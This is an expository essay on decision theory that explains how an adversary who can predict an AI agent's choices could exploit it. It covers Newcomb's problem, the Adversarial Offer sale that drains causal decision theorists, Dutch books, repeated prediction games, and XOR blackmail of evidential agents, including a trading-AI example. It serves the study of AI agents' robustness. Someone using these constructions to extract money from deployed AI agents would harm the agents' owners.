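# How adversaries could steer AI agents into decision problems their decision theory handles badly

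## The decision theories, the adversary and the proposal to stay within well-understood problems

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, such as a person, a company or a computer program, ought to choose when it is unsure of the outcome. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have developed several rival theories. For each of the well-known ones, there are problems in which an agent that follows it loses money or rewards someone who threatens it. Most of these problems began as thought experiments for checking a theory against considered judgement. They become a practical matter if AI agents buy, negotiate or sign contracts for their owners, because someone who knows how such an agent chooses may be able to steer it, which means deliberately bringing it into a situation because it is known to choose badly there.

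### Expected value

The theories all start with an agent that takes the option with the highest expected value. To calculate an option's expected value, the agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. For example, a ticket with a one-in-four chance of paying $100 has an expected value of $25. The dollars stand for whatever the agent cares about, which economists call utility.

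The probabilities are difficult because they can depend on the option chosen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who decides not to study because he reasons that the effort is wasted whether he is going to pass or fail. He ignores that studying raises his chance of passing. He needs the probability of passing *if he studies*, which can refer either to what studying would bring about or to what his studying would be evidence for. The two readings usually give the same number, but they can differ. For example, when a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is evidence that the next toss will also be heads, although the first toss has no influence on the second.

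### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem is the standard case in which the two readings lead to different choices. The philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives the following version. An agent stands before two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only box B ("one-boxing"). Before leaving, a predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only that box. In this and later cases, a predictor is someone who forecasts the agent's choice better than chance and arranges the situation according to the forecast.

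| | She predicted one-boxing | She predicted two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value, holding fixed whatever the act cannot influence. The contents of box B are already settled, so they count as fixed. Let *p* be the agent's probability that the box is full. One-boxing is then worth *p* × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth *p* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000, which comes to *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is $1,000 better whatever *p* is, so the predictor's 99% record doesn't affect the comparison. But the predictor can follow this reasoning too, and she will usually have left box B empty.

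Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent chooses the act that would be the best news, meaning the one with the highest expected value conditional on choosing it. Here the record matters a great deal:

- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.
- Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

The EDT agent takes only box B. It would do the same with a far weaker predictor. If she is right with probability *q*, whichever way the agent chooses, EDT favors one-boxing when *q* × $1,000,000 exceeds (1 − *q*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000, which happens when *q* is above 50.05%.

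A policy-selecting decision theory chooses the best policy, a rule that assigns an act to every situation the agent might meet, and then follows it in each case. Updateless decision theory and functional decision theory (FDT) are the main examples. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an FDT agent as treating its choice as the output of a fixed mathematical function that the predictor has also computed in her model of the agent. They compare the agent and the model to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which give the same answer to the same sum if both work properly. When the agent considers a different output from the function, it therefore supposes that both its act and the prediction would be different. It again expects $990,000 from taking one box and $11,000 from taking both, so it takes one.

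EDT and FDT agree here, but they diverge in a variant where both boxes are transparent and the predictor fills box B if and only if she predicts that the agent would leave box A behind on seeing both boxes full. If both boxes are full, the CDT agent takes both, as before. So does the EDT agent, because it already knows that the million is there and the only good news left is the extra $1,000. The FDT agent leaves the $1,000 behind. An agent with the rule "leave box A if box B is full" will find box B full about 99 times in 100 and average about $990,000, whereas an agent that always takes both will average $11,000. A policy-selecting agent gives up something in the case it faces because its rule earns more on average across all the cases that might have arisen. The same trait will matter when the other party is making threats.

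Philosophers have not settled which of these agents is rational. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causalists commonly reply that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. They say it may be wise to become disposed to one-box beforehand, but two-boxing is still the right act once the boxes are set. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor responds only to what the agent will do, regardless of its reasoning, and that an agent has some control over what it does. Much of this dispute can be left open when considering steering, because an opponent only needs to know what an agent will do in a given situation and what that is worth.

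The gap in FDT is harder to leave aside. An agent that follows FDT must work out which things in the world depend on the output of its decision function. Yudkowsky and Soares call finding a method for this perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT. In an exchange about another of his papers, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Soares wrote that researchers know how to handle such dependencies in many simple cases but not yet in general.

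It is also uncertain how well any of these theories describes real AI systems. Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, sees no inherent reason to expect an advanced system to follow one coherent decision theory everywhere. A passage in *Indirect decision theory*, an article on the AI alignment site Arbital, similarly expresses doubt that a superintelligent system would simply calculate the expected value of every possible act and choose the highest. Calling a system a "CDT agent" is therefore a claim about how it chooses in some class of situations, whatever goes on inside it. An adversary can still exploit this pattern of choices, because it needs to hold only in the situation the adversary sets up.

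### Problems met by chance and problems built by an opponent

Someone who grants that CDT does badly in Newcomb's problem may still see little reason to give it up, because nobody expects to meet a predictor like the one in the problem. If the predictor is 99% accurate, a two-boxer gets $979,000 less on average than a one-boxer. But if the chance of ever facing the problem is one in a million, the expected loss is about 98 cents, too little to justify the trouble of replacing the theory.

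That calculation assumes the one-in-a-million figure is fixed, like the chance of a lightning strike. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, point out that this stops being reasonable once another person can profit from the agent's mistake, since that person then has an incentive to create the situation. How often the agent meets the problem then depends on how much the opponent stands to gain and how easily he can set it up. Casper makes a related point about advanced AI. He defines an "Achilles heel" as a weakness that leads to predictably bad choices in certain situations but seldom or never causes failures in the situations a system naturally encounters. Ordinary use would give developers little reason to suspect such a weakness.

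Two standard constructions turn a flaw in an agent's choices into a loss, and both names will recur.

A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together guarantee it a loss. An agent that pays 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains tomorrow, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it does not, spends $1.20 and collects $1 whether or not it rains.

A money pump is a sequence of trades, each permitted by an agent's preferences, that leaves the agent with less than it started with. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a cent for each trade to a fruit it prefers. After three trades, it can end up with the fruit it started with and three cents less.

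Constructions of this sort make different demands on whoever sets them up. There are five things that an opponent may need, though few schemes call for all of them:

1. Knowledge of how the agent decides. The opponent may have its source code or a description of its decision rule, or may infer the rule from past choices.
2. Some power to predict the agent. If the agent is a deterministic program and the opponent has the source code, then, as Oesterheld and Conitzer observe, prediction can be perfect. In other cases a small edge over guessing may do.
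3. Control over the situation. Someone has to fill the boxes, set the prices, decide the order of the offers or choose what the agent gets to see.
4. A gain from the agent's mistake. Without one, an opponent has no reason to go to the expense.
5. The agent's consent to take part. A buyer can walk away from a sale, whereas the target of a threat does not get to choose whether to receive it.

Newcomb's problem meets most of these conditions but makes a poor attack, because the predictor doesn't profit from it. She knows enough about the agent to be right 99% of the time, she controls the boxes, and the agent is happy to play, but she gives money away to nearly everyone who plays, including two-boxers. She couldn't easily recover the money with an entry fee. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that a CDT agent may foresee that box B will be empty, and it would then refuse to pay more than $1,000 to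 play. An opponent who wants a profit has to change the payoffs, and a suitable change can lead a CDT agent to lose money voluntarily.

An adversary may need to know which decision theory an agent follows for a scheme to work. Soares gives an example in the MIRI exchange. An agent may take either $1 or $100. There is a minute chance that a cosmic ray will strike its brain and make it do the opposite of what it normally would, and if it learns that this has happened, it will have to spend $1,000 on a hospital visit. The agent is also told that it takes the $100 if and only if the ray has struck. For an EDT agent, taking the $100 would be news that it is $900 worse off on balance, so it takes the $1, which makes the statement true. A CDT agent reasons that taking the $100 cannot cause a cosmic ray to strike, so it takes the $100, which makes the statement false. An FDT agent does the same.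 The statement therefore changes only the EDT agent's choice, and Soares concludes that the design of an algorithm determines how far anyone can put it in bad situations.

### The restricted-domain strategy

If every available decision theory fails on some problems, one option is the restricted-domain strategy, in which an agent relies on its theory only in a class of problems where the theory is known to work, until a more general theory is available.

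The idea has a precedent in the work of Leonard Savage, the statistician whose 1954 axioms underlie much of modern expected-utility theory. Savage meant the axioms only for what he called small worlds, in which the agent can work out in advance what every piece of information it might later receive would mean for its choices. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, recalls that Savage thought it "preposterous" to apply the theory anywhere else. Binmore compares the theory to Euclid's geometry. The angles of a triangle drawn in a field add up to 180 degrees as nearly as anyone could measure, but those of a triangle drawn across a large part of the earth's surface can add up to much more. A surveyor who works only in fields can still use Euclid's geometry.

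Yudkowsky and Soares show that CDT, EDT and FDT all give the same answer whenever the agent's act causes everything that correlates with it, apart from the agent's own decision function. One could therefore draw the boundary differently and count a problem as well understood if it meets this condition. A problem fails the condition when, for example, another party is predicting the agent.

Newcomb's problem is about as small as a world can be in Savage's sense, because it has two options and two possible states of the boxes, and an agent can think it through completely beforehand. But the three theories do not all agree on it. Anyone who proposes to keep an agent within well-understood problems therefore has to specify whether they mean small worlds or problems on which the theories agree.

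Whatever the class of problems, the strategy has two parts, a domain test and a fallback. A restricted agent uses the domain test to decide whether a situation belongs to the class. The test might look for features such as signs that someone has predicted the agent's choice, or it might run several decision theories and check whether they agree. The fallback is what the agent does when a situation fails the test, such as declining, waiting or asking a human. Existing proposals for restricted AI contain similar parts under other names. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, for instance, describes an AI that models other minds only in approved ways and that might need, among other things, a way to detect when it is starting on a forbidden kind of model and a way to stop the attempt.

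An agent built this way uses the fallback instead of its decision theory in the problems that the test excludes. Security engineers call the set of points at which an opponent can act on a system to make it fail its attack surface. The restriction may make that surface smaller, because the opponent can no longer exploit the theory's bad answers, or the opponent may be able to use the test and the fallback to work out where to attack.

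## The Adversarial Offer, a sale on which causal decision theorists lose

Oesterheld and Conitzer rearrange the payoffs of Newcomb's problem so that the predictor is a seller who profits from any buyer following CDT. They call this the Adversarial Offer.

A seller offers two boxes, B1 and B2, for $1 each. A buyer may purchase one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box that she expected him not to take. Both believe that her prediction is right with probability 0.75. The buyer knows the rules and has no source of randomness that she cannot predict.

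| The seller predicted that he would | B1 holds | B2 holds |
|---|---|---|
| buy B1 | $0 | $3 |
| buy B2 | $3 | $0 |
| buy nothing | $3 | $3 |

If the seller predicted the buyer's choice correctly, the box he takes is empty. She therefore collects $1 per sale and pays out $3 only a quarter of the time, for an average gain of $1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25. An EDT buyer expects to lose $0.25 and declines, as does an FDT buyer.

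A CDT buyer cannot affect yesterday's prediction, so he values each box by how likely he thought it was to be full before he considered his own choice. Let *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₀ be his probabilities that the seller predicted he would buy B1, buy B2 and buy nothing, respectively.

- B1 is full if she predicted B2 or no purchase, which has probability *p*₂ + *p*₀.
- B2 is full if she predicted B1 or no purchase, which has probability *p*₁ + *p*₀.

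These two probabilities add up to *p*₁ + *p*₂ + 2*p*₀, which equals 1 + *p*₀ because *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₀ sum to 1. The total is at least 1, so the two probabilities cannot both be below 1/2. The buyer must therefore think that at least one box has an even chance or better of being full, which makes it worth at least 0.5 × $3 = $1.50 to him, or $0.50 more than its price. For example, if he thinks there is a 60% chance that she predicted B1, 30% that she predicted B2 and 10% that she predicted no purchase, he thinks B2 is full with probability 0.7 and values it at $2.10, while it costs $1.

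The proof holds whatever the buyer believes about the prediction, so the seller does not need to know his beliefs. Once he has paid, he agrees with her about the box's value. His purchase is evidence about what she predicted, so he now thinks that his box is empty with probability 0.75 and is worth only $0.75. He could have foreseen this change of mind, but it does not affect his choice under the standard form of CDT.

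### How little accuracy the seller needs

The scheme works with a much weaker predictor. A CDT buyer always takes one of the two boxes, so a seller who guesses at random is already right half the time. Suppose that she does slightly better and is right with probability 1/2 + *e*, and that she uses a prize of *X* dollars instead of $3. Two conditions have to hold:

- The buyer must want a box whatever he believes, so *X*/2 has to exceed $1. The prize must be more than $2.
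- The seller must profit on average, so $1 − (1/2 − *e*) × *X* has to be positive. The prize must be less than $2/(1 − 2*e*).

If *e* is above zero, some prizes always fall between these limits. At 55% accuracy, *e* is 0.05 and the upper limit is about $2.22. With a prize of $2.10, the seller gains $1 − 0.45 × $2.10 = $0.055 per sale, while the buyer expects a profit of at least 0.5 × $2.10 − $1 = $0.05. Both expect a profit, although the sale only moves money from one to the other.

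| Seller's accuracy | Prize must be below | Seller's average gain with a $2.02 prize |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | $2.04 | $0.01 |
| 55% | $2.22 | $0.09 |
| 75% | $4.00 | $0.50 |
| 100% | no limit | $1.00 |

A gain of one cent per dollar is small, but the seller can raise the price and the prize together. At 51% accuracy, a $1,000 box with a $2,020 prize would earn her an average of about $10 per sale.

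Being hard to predict would protect a CDT buyer from this loss only if the buyer were completely unpredictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer doubt that people can be that unpredictable, and point to rock-paper-scissors, which has a similar structure. By October 2020, one online program that predicts its human opponents' moves had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61% more often than it lost. A deterministic program is even easier to predict than these players if the seller has its source code.

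### Paying to avoid the sale

A buyer who takes the Adversarial Offer loses money on average, but a quarter of the time he finds $3 in his box and comes out $2 ahead. Oesterheld and Conitzer make the loss certain by adding an earlier step. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will put the boxes on sale on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer cannot commit on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday.

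On Monday, a CDT buyer treats Tuesday's choice like any other event he can forecast. He knows he would buy a box, though perhaps not which one, and that it would be empty 75% of the time. He therefore expects to lose $0.25 on Tuesday and pays $0.20 to avoid it. The two-day version is a Dutch book because he loses $0.20 whatever is in the boxes, when he could have kept his money by refusing on both days.

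Paying on Monday is sensible for an agent that expects to buy a box on Tuesday. An agent that followed EDT on Monday and knew that it would follow CDT on Tuesday would pay too. The seller would prefer that the agent refuse, because she expects to make $0.25 from the boxes. The mistake that makes the loss possible is buying a box on Tuesday.

On a strict definition, the bookmaker in a Dutch book knows no more than the customer. The Adversarial Offer meets this condition if an outside predictor fills the boxes and hands them to a seller who never looks inside.

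A more serious defense is that agents often have good reason to change their minds over time. Causalists already say this about Newcomb's problem, where a CDT agent favors one-boxing before the predictor examines it but takes both boxes afterwards, because it can influence the boxes' contents only before the examination. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that explanation for Newcomb's problem but find nothing comparable here, since the seller has already made her prediction by Monday and nothing happens between the two decisions to change what the buyer can influence. He changes his mind only because Tuesday's choice is now in the present rather than the future.

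### Earlier problems of the same kind

Decision theorists already knew of problems in which deciding on one option gives an agent a reason to prefer another. In Death in Damascus, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced to decision theory in 1981, Death has predicted whether a man will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow and will wait for him there. If the man decides on Aleppo, he has reason to think he would be safer in Damascus, and vice versa. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) calls such problems unstable and argues that FDT handles them correctly.

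The Frustrater, by Jack Spencer and Ian Wells, adds a safe option. An agent may take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. A reliable predictor has divided $100 between the boxes. She put it all in B if she predicted A, all in A if she predicted B, and $50 in each if she predicted the envelope. Whatever the agent believes, the causal expected values of the two boxes add up to $100, so at least one box has an expected value of $50 or more. A CDT agent therefore takes a box instead of the envelope, and almost always finds it empty. Oesterheld and Conitzer's proof is very similar, but their buyer loses his own money to the seller.

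Spencer's *An argument against causal decision theory* gives a two-step version. An agent chooses between Room 1, where it gets $35, and Room 2, where it faces the Frustrater. An agent that knows it will follow CDT expects to get about $0 in Room 2, so it chooses Room 1, although it could have taken the $40 envelope in Room 2. Spencer thinks this refutes CDT, because a rational agent should always prefer a decision in which it knows some option pays $40 to one in which every option pays $35. He does not think losing money over a sequence of choices is enough to refute a theory, citing a problem he adapts from the philosopher Arif Ahmed.

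In Ahmed's insurance case, an agent first faces a form of Newcomb's problem and then, before looking in the opaque box, has to bet on whether the predictor was right. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) gives the original payoffs. The opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected one-boxing and nothing otherwise, and the transparent box is empty. A bet that the prediction was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. Taking both boxes and betting on "right" guarantees $25, while taking one box and betting on "wrong" guarantees $75. Yet any agent that thinks the predictor is more than 75% reliable will bet on "right".

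Spencer changes the amounts so that the agent can lose money. The transparent box now holds $10, and the opaque box holds either $50 or a debt of $50.

| Plan | Opaque box holds $50 | Opaque box holds a $50 debt |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $75 | −$125 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet "right" | −$15 | −$15 |
| Both boxes, bet "wrong" | $135 | −$65 |

Suppose the predictor is 90% reliable and the agent initially thinks the $50 and the debt are equally likely. The agent knows that it will bet on "right" later. Under CDT, taking one box is worth 0.5 × $75 − 0.5 × $125 = −$25, and taking both is worth −$15. So the agent takes both boxes and loses $15 for certain, although another plan would have given it $25 for certain.

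Spencer finds nothing irrational in either step. He compares the earlier and later selves to two players in a prisoner's dilemma, where each makes the choice that is better for it whatever the other does, and both end up worse off. He adds that this does not excuse the agent in the two rooms, because if it thinks the $100 is equally likely to be in either box, both selves value every option in Room 2 above the $35 in Room 1.

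The insurance case is also less dependable for an opponent than the Adversarial Offer, because the loss depends on what the agent believes at the start. If the agent thinks the debt is less than 45% likely, it takes one box instead, a plan that earns $55 on average with a 90% reliable predictor.

### Defending CDT by being unpredictable

Apart from arguing that such cases fall outside CDT's scope, the most direct defense is to stop the seller from predicting the buyer's choice. If he picks a box by tossing a coin whose result she cannot predict, he gets a full box half the time. At the original prices, he makes an average profit of 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, and she loses the same amount.

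CDT never gives the buyer a reason to prefer tossing a coin to choosing a box himself. Tossing is worth the average of the two boxes, which cannot exceed the value of the better box. He is willing to toss only if he values the boxes equally, and even then CDT would also allow him to choose in alphabetical order. The seller may be able to remove the tie by always adding an extra cent to B1.

The seller can also penalize randomizing. She could leave both boxes empty if she predicts that the buyer will toss a coin. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that this could backfire, because a buyer who suspects that the boxes are empty may decide not to buy. It works better if she watches him choose and removes the money if he tosses a coin. Tossing it would then *cause* him to lose his dollar, so a CDT buyer chooses a box directly, as in the original sale. This requires a seller who can watch the decision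 and still reach the boxes, which is a much greater advantage than a small edge in prediction. The buyer could prevent it by having a third party seal the boxes first.

Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who defends CDT, thinks the buyer doesn't need a coin. In *More troublesome sequential choices*, he objects that Oesterheld and Conitzer's buyer relies on the beliefs he had before he began to deliberate. In the form of CDT that Schwarz prefers, an option has to maximize expected value at the moment of choice. As the buyer leans toward B1, he becomes more confident that B1 is empty, which pushes him toward B2, and leaning toward B2 pushes him back toward B1. He should therefore remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how this indecision will end, the buyer makes the same average profit as one who tosses a coin. He then has no reason to pay $0.20 on Monday, and he does better than an EDT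 buyer, who makes nothing.

If the seller *can* foresee how it will end, Schwarz accepts that no choice is stable. He says that declining still seems better than buying, though he could understand the view that rationality doesn't settle the choice. He sees no appeal in the idea that buying is right. He also thinks it is fine to pay the $0.20 if you know you are inclined to buy a box anyway.

Neal makes a similar argument about the insurance case. He imagines a participant with a button that switches a display between "1" and "2" boxes, and a timer that makes the displayed choice final at an unknown moment. A participant who uses CDT to pick a plan for both stages keeps finding the other option better and keeps pressing the button, so the final choice is effectively random. Neal concludes that a ban on randomizing in that problem would also ban CDT. He also thinks that predicting the choice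 with even 80% accuracy would require a detailed simulation of the participant's thoughts. He asks whether the same argument would make the Adversarial Offer impossible to set up, but leaves the question open.

There are two reasons to doubt that it would, at least for software. First, Neal's participants are human, and he traces their unpredictability to things like stray thoughts about dinner and fidgeting in an uncomfortable chair. A deterministic program will waver in the same way each time it runs on the same inputs. Second, the insurance case needs a predictor who is right more than 75% of the time, whereas the seller only has to be right more than half the time.

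Indecision offers less protection in an example by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, which Schwarz discusses. An agent must take one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one in the cycle. A reliable predictor puts nothing in the box she expects the agent to end up with, $100 in the next box and a $100 debt in the one after that.

Suppose the agent has taken A. If it is about to swap, the predictor probably expected it to end up with B, so A holds a debt of $100 and B holds nothing. If it is about to keep A, then A probably holds nothing and B holds $100. Either way, B is worth $100 more than A and swapping costs $60, so a CDT agent swaps. But it has then spent $60 on a box that is probably empty. An EDT agent keeps A and breaks even.

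Schwarz finds this case more troubling than the Adversarial Offer, though he defends the swap by arguing that the setup favors EDT agents, as Newcomb's problem does. The case is limited as an attack because the agent must take one of the boxes to begin with. A CDT agent free to refuse could foresee the $60 loss and decline.

### Changing the theory

Other causalists would keep two-boxing in Newcomb's problem but modify CDT. One proposal requires a choice to be ratifiable, meaning that it still looks best to a CDT agent who knows it will make that choice. Taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem passes this test, but none of the three options in the Adversarial Offer does. A buyer who knows he will take B1 would rather have B2, and a buyer who knows he will take B2 would rather have B1. A buyer who knows he will decline thinks both boxes are probably full and would rather buy one.

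If the buyer can randomize unpredictably, a 50–50 choice between the boxes is ratifiable and makes money. But if the seller leaves both boxes empty whenever she predicts that he will randomize, he would rather not buy once he knows he is about to toss a coin, so randomizing is no longer ratifiable and he has no ratifiable option left.

Another idea is that the agent should consider that it might be the predictor's simulation. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, explain how this can make a CDT agent one-box in Newcomb's problem. If the agent is in the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million. If it is outside, taking one box costs it $1,000. If both are equally likely, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff, by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500. They prove that, over a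 wide range of problems, the policy that would have been best to adopt in advance is among the policies such an agent can choose.

Their results assume that the agent can randomize, and they note that the form of CDT they use does not work well otherwise. The Adversarial Offer shows why. Suppose a buyer who cannot randomize intends to decline and thinks he may be in the seller's simulation. If he is the real buyer, the simulated one has declined, so both boxes are full and buying one would earn him $2. If he is the simulated buyer, the real one is going to decline, so nothing he does will affect the outcome. He would therefore rather buy, and he abandons his intention to decline.

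Another modification applies CDT to whole policies, so on Tuesday the buyer follows the plan he would have committed to on Monday. The plan "refuse the fee and buy nothing" is better than "pay the fee" by $0.20 in every case, so he never pays, and the Dutch book fails. *A plan-based causal decision theory* (Rothfus, 2022) also proposes a version of CDT built on plans, which avoids the bad choice in Spencer's two rooms. Rothfus blames that choice on a mismatch in how causalists value present and future acts.

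However, the seller has already filled the boxes by Monday, so a causal decision theorist still thinks the best plan is to buy one. The buyer saves the $0.20 fee and then loses an average of $0.25 on Tuesday. When there is only one decision to make, planning makes no difference.

Oesterheld and Conitzer also find it hard to say which moment the plan should date from. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor examines the agent on Friday, and the agent faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If the agent follows the plan it would have made before its first decision, it one-boxes, because on Thursday it could still influence the prediction. Without the peppermint choice, its first decision would come after the prediction, and it would take both boxes. They also ask what happens if the buyer's wife, who shares his bank account, beliefs and decision theory, decides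 on Monday whether to pay the fee. They see no clear answer.

Giving up precise probabilities protects the buyer better. He considers several sets of odds instead of one, including some on which B1 is probably empty and some on which B2 is. He judges each option by the odds worst for it. If the worst case for each box is an 80% chance that it is empty, he values buying either at 0.2 × $3 − $1 = −$0.40 and declines. He still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because that is better by $1,000 on any odds.

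This buyer misses some opportunities. He may refuse both of two complementary bets, while an ordinary expected-value maximizer will always accept at least one. He could also turn down an honest seller who put $3 in one of two boxes without saying which.

Ordinary risk aversion may also help. Solomon, in *Risk averse Causalists arent so easily frustrated*, uses it to defend causalists against the Frustrater, where a cautious agent has a reason to take the certain $40. Solomon acknowledges that risk aversion cannot be the whole answer to problems of this kind. An accurate seller can also afford to offer a cautious buyer a larger prize. At 90% accuracy, she profits on average from any prize below $10. If she offers $9, the buyer thinks he is risking $1 for at least an even chance of $9, and she still makes an average of $1 − 0.1 × $9 = $0.10 per sale.

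### Repeated games and games without a predictor

A CDT buyer who keeps opening empty boxes may not learn from it. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, devised a repeated game that shows why. In each round, the player says "zero" or "one", or leaves. If the predictor has guessed the digit, the player loses 1 unit and plays again. If she has guessed wrong, the player gains 3 units and the game ends. Whatever probabilities the player assigns to her guess, at least one digit has a 50% or higher chance of differing from it, so another round always seems to be worth at least 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 unit.

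After a long run of losses, the player can infer that the predictor is good, but not which digit she has guessed this time. Armstrong concludes that the player will never stop voluntarily, whereas an EDT or FDT player would leave after a few rounds. If the predictor is right with probability *q* in every round, the player loses an average of *q*/(1 − *q*) times before it wins, so the game is worth 3 − *q*/(1 − *q*) units on average. That is zero at 75% accuracy, −6 at 90% and −96 at 99%.

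Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI safety researcher, suggested that a bookie wouldn't need a predictor if he had several very similar CDT agents to bet against, because he could exploit their failure to coordinate. For example, the bookie could put two copies of the same program in separate rooms and let each pay $1 to name a color, red or blue. A copy that names a color wins $3 unless the other copy has named the same one. Each copy treats the other's choice as fixed, so by the same proof as before, it expects to gain at least $0.50 by naming one of the colors. If the program is deterministic and both copies get the same inputs, they name the same color. Each copy's choice then serves as a perfect prediction of the other's, and the bookie keeps $2.

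A commenter on the forum question *When is CDT Dutch-Bookable?* proposed a game among many CDT agents, reasoning that Death in Damascus would be very hard to stage in real life because it needs a mind-reader and most CDT agents would not let anyone read their minds. An agent can refuse to let a stranger examine it, but it may not control how many copies of itself are running or who else is dealing with them.

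## Blackmail by a predictor who knows whether the victim will pay

An EDT buyer turns down the Adversarial Offer because buying a box would be bad news about what is in it. The same concern for news leaves EDT open to a different scheme, in which the opponent makes paying good news. Decision theorists call this scheme XOR blackmail, after the logical term for "exactly one of two statements is true".

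### A letter that is good news for anyone who pays

Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, devised the scheme, and Levinstein and Soares gave it a household setting in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. A homeowner has heard a rumor that his house has termites, which would cost him $1,000,000. A predictor with a strong reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumor is true. She also predicts how he would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. She sends the letter if and only if exactly one of these statements is true:

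- The house is sound, and he will pay on receiving the letter.
- The house has termites, and he will not pay on receiving the letter.

The letter explains this rule. Assume for now that her predictions are always right.

An EDT homeowner who gets the letter pays, because paying is better news than refusing. If he pays, his house must be sound and he loses $1,000, whereas if he refuses, it must have termites and he loses $1,000,000.

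A CDT homeowner reasons that his choice doesn't affect whether he has termites. If *p* is his probability of having them, refusing costs him *p* × $1,000,000 on average and paying costs $1,000 more, so he refuses.

An FDT homeowner also refuses, but he decides by comparing policies. His policy affects in which cases the letter comes, because the sender predicts it, but not whether the house has termites.

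| | House is sound | House has termites |
|---|---|---|
| Owner who would pay | letter comes, loses $1,000 | no letter, loses $1,000,000 |
| Owner who would refuse | no letter, loses nothing | letter comes, loses $1,000,000 |

Suppose there is a 1% chance of termites. The average losses are then:

- Payers: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990.
- Refusers: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000.

Payers get termites exactly as often as refusers, so the extra $990 buys no protection. (The formula in *Cheating Death in Damascus* charges payers $1,000 even when no letter comes, which would make their loss $11,000 and leave the ranking the same.)

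The sender needs to know the state of the house and how its owner would respond to her letter. She also needs a reputation for honesty so that he believes her. She does not need any power to harm him, since the scheme involves no threat despite being called blackmail.

The blackmailer makes money only from payers, who earn her an average of $990 each. A refuser gets a letter only when he has termites, and he sends her nothing. She still has to write to refusers, because if she wrote only to payers with sound houses, a letter would prove that the house was sound whatever its owner did next, and an EDT owner who knew this would keep his money.

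In the original version, the victim is an AI system that trades on the stock market and thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who has its source code sends it a letter of the same kind, asking for $100 million. A trader that refuses such letters loses an average of 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million to scandals. A trader that pays loses the same amount to scandals and another 0.996 × $100 million = $99.6 million to the researcher.

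The scheme doesn't require perfect prediction. In the exchange MIRI published, Soares says that it works at 99% accuracy, and probably even at 51% if termites cost enough compared with the payment. His claim holds if the chance of termites is 1% and the sender is equally accurate about payers and refusers. At 99% accuracy, an owner who refuses after getting the letter has a 50% chance of termites, and one who pays has a chance of about 0.01%. The EDT owner therefore compares an expected loss of $500,000 with one of about $1,100, and pays. At 51% accuracy, the chances are about 1.04% and 0.96%. The difference in expected damage is about $790, so he would refuse to send $1,000 but would send $700.

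### Defenses of EDT

One argument for paying once the letter has arrived is that, if the sender is always right, every recipient who pays has a sound house and every one who refuses has termites. Soares's correspondent in the MIRI exchange suggests that never paying is the best strategy at the outset, but that paying is best for someone who is going to receive a letter. Soares replies that paying has no effect on the termites at either point, so the owner is "basically just burning $1000".

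The comparison among recipients is also misleading because it leaves out refusers with sound houses. They make up 99 of every 100 refusers, and the sender never contacts them.

Defenders of EDT have a standard reply to an older objection, the smoking lesion. In this imaginary case, smoking does not cause cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and an urge to smoke. An EDT agent seems to have a reason not to smoke, since smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. According to the "tickle defense", which the philosopher Ellery Eells developed, the agent can already feel the urge, and once it has taken that into account, smoking is no further evidence of the lesion.

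The 2017 version of *Cheating Death in Damascus* explains that Soares and Levinstein chose XOR blackmail partly because this defense fails there. The sender's rule ties the termites to the payment itself, so no feeling the owner notices beforehand can replace the evidence from his choice.

Requiring the choice to be ratifiable doesn't help either, because paying is ratifiable and refusing is not. An owner who is sure he will pay believes his house is sound and thinks refusing would mean he has termites. An owner who is sure he will refuse believes he has termites and thinks paying would mean he has none. Casper likewise concludes that neither defense protects EDT when the correlation is perfect.

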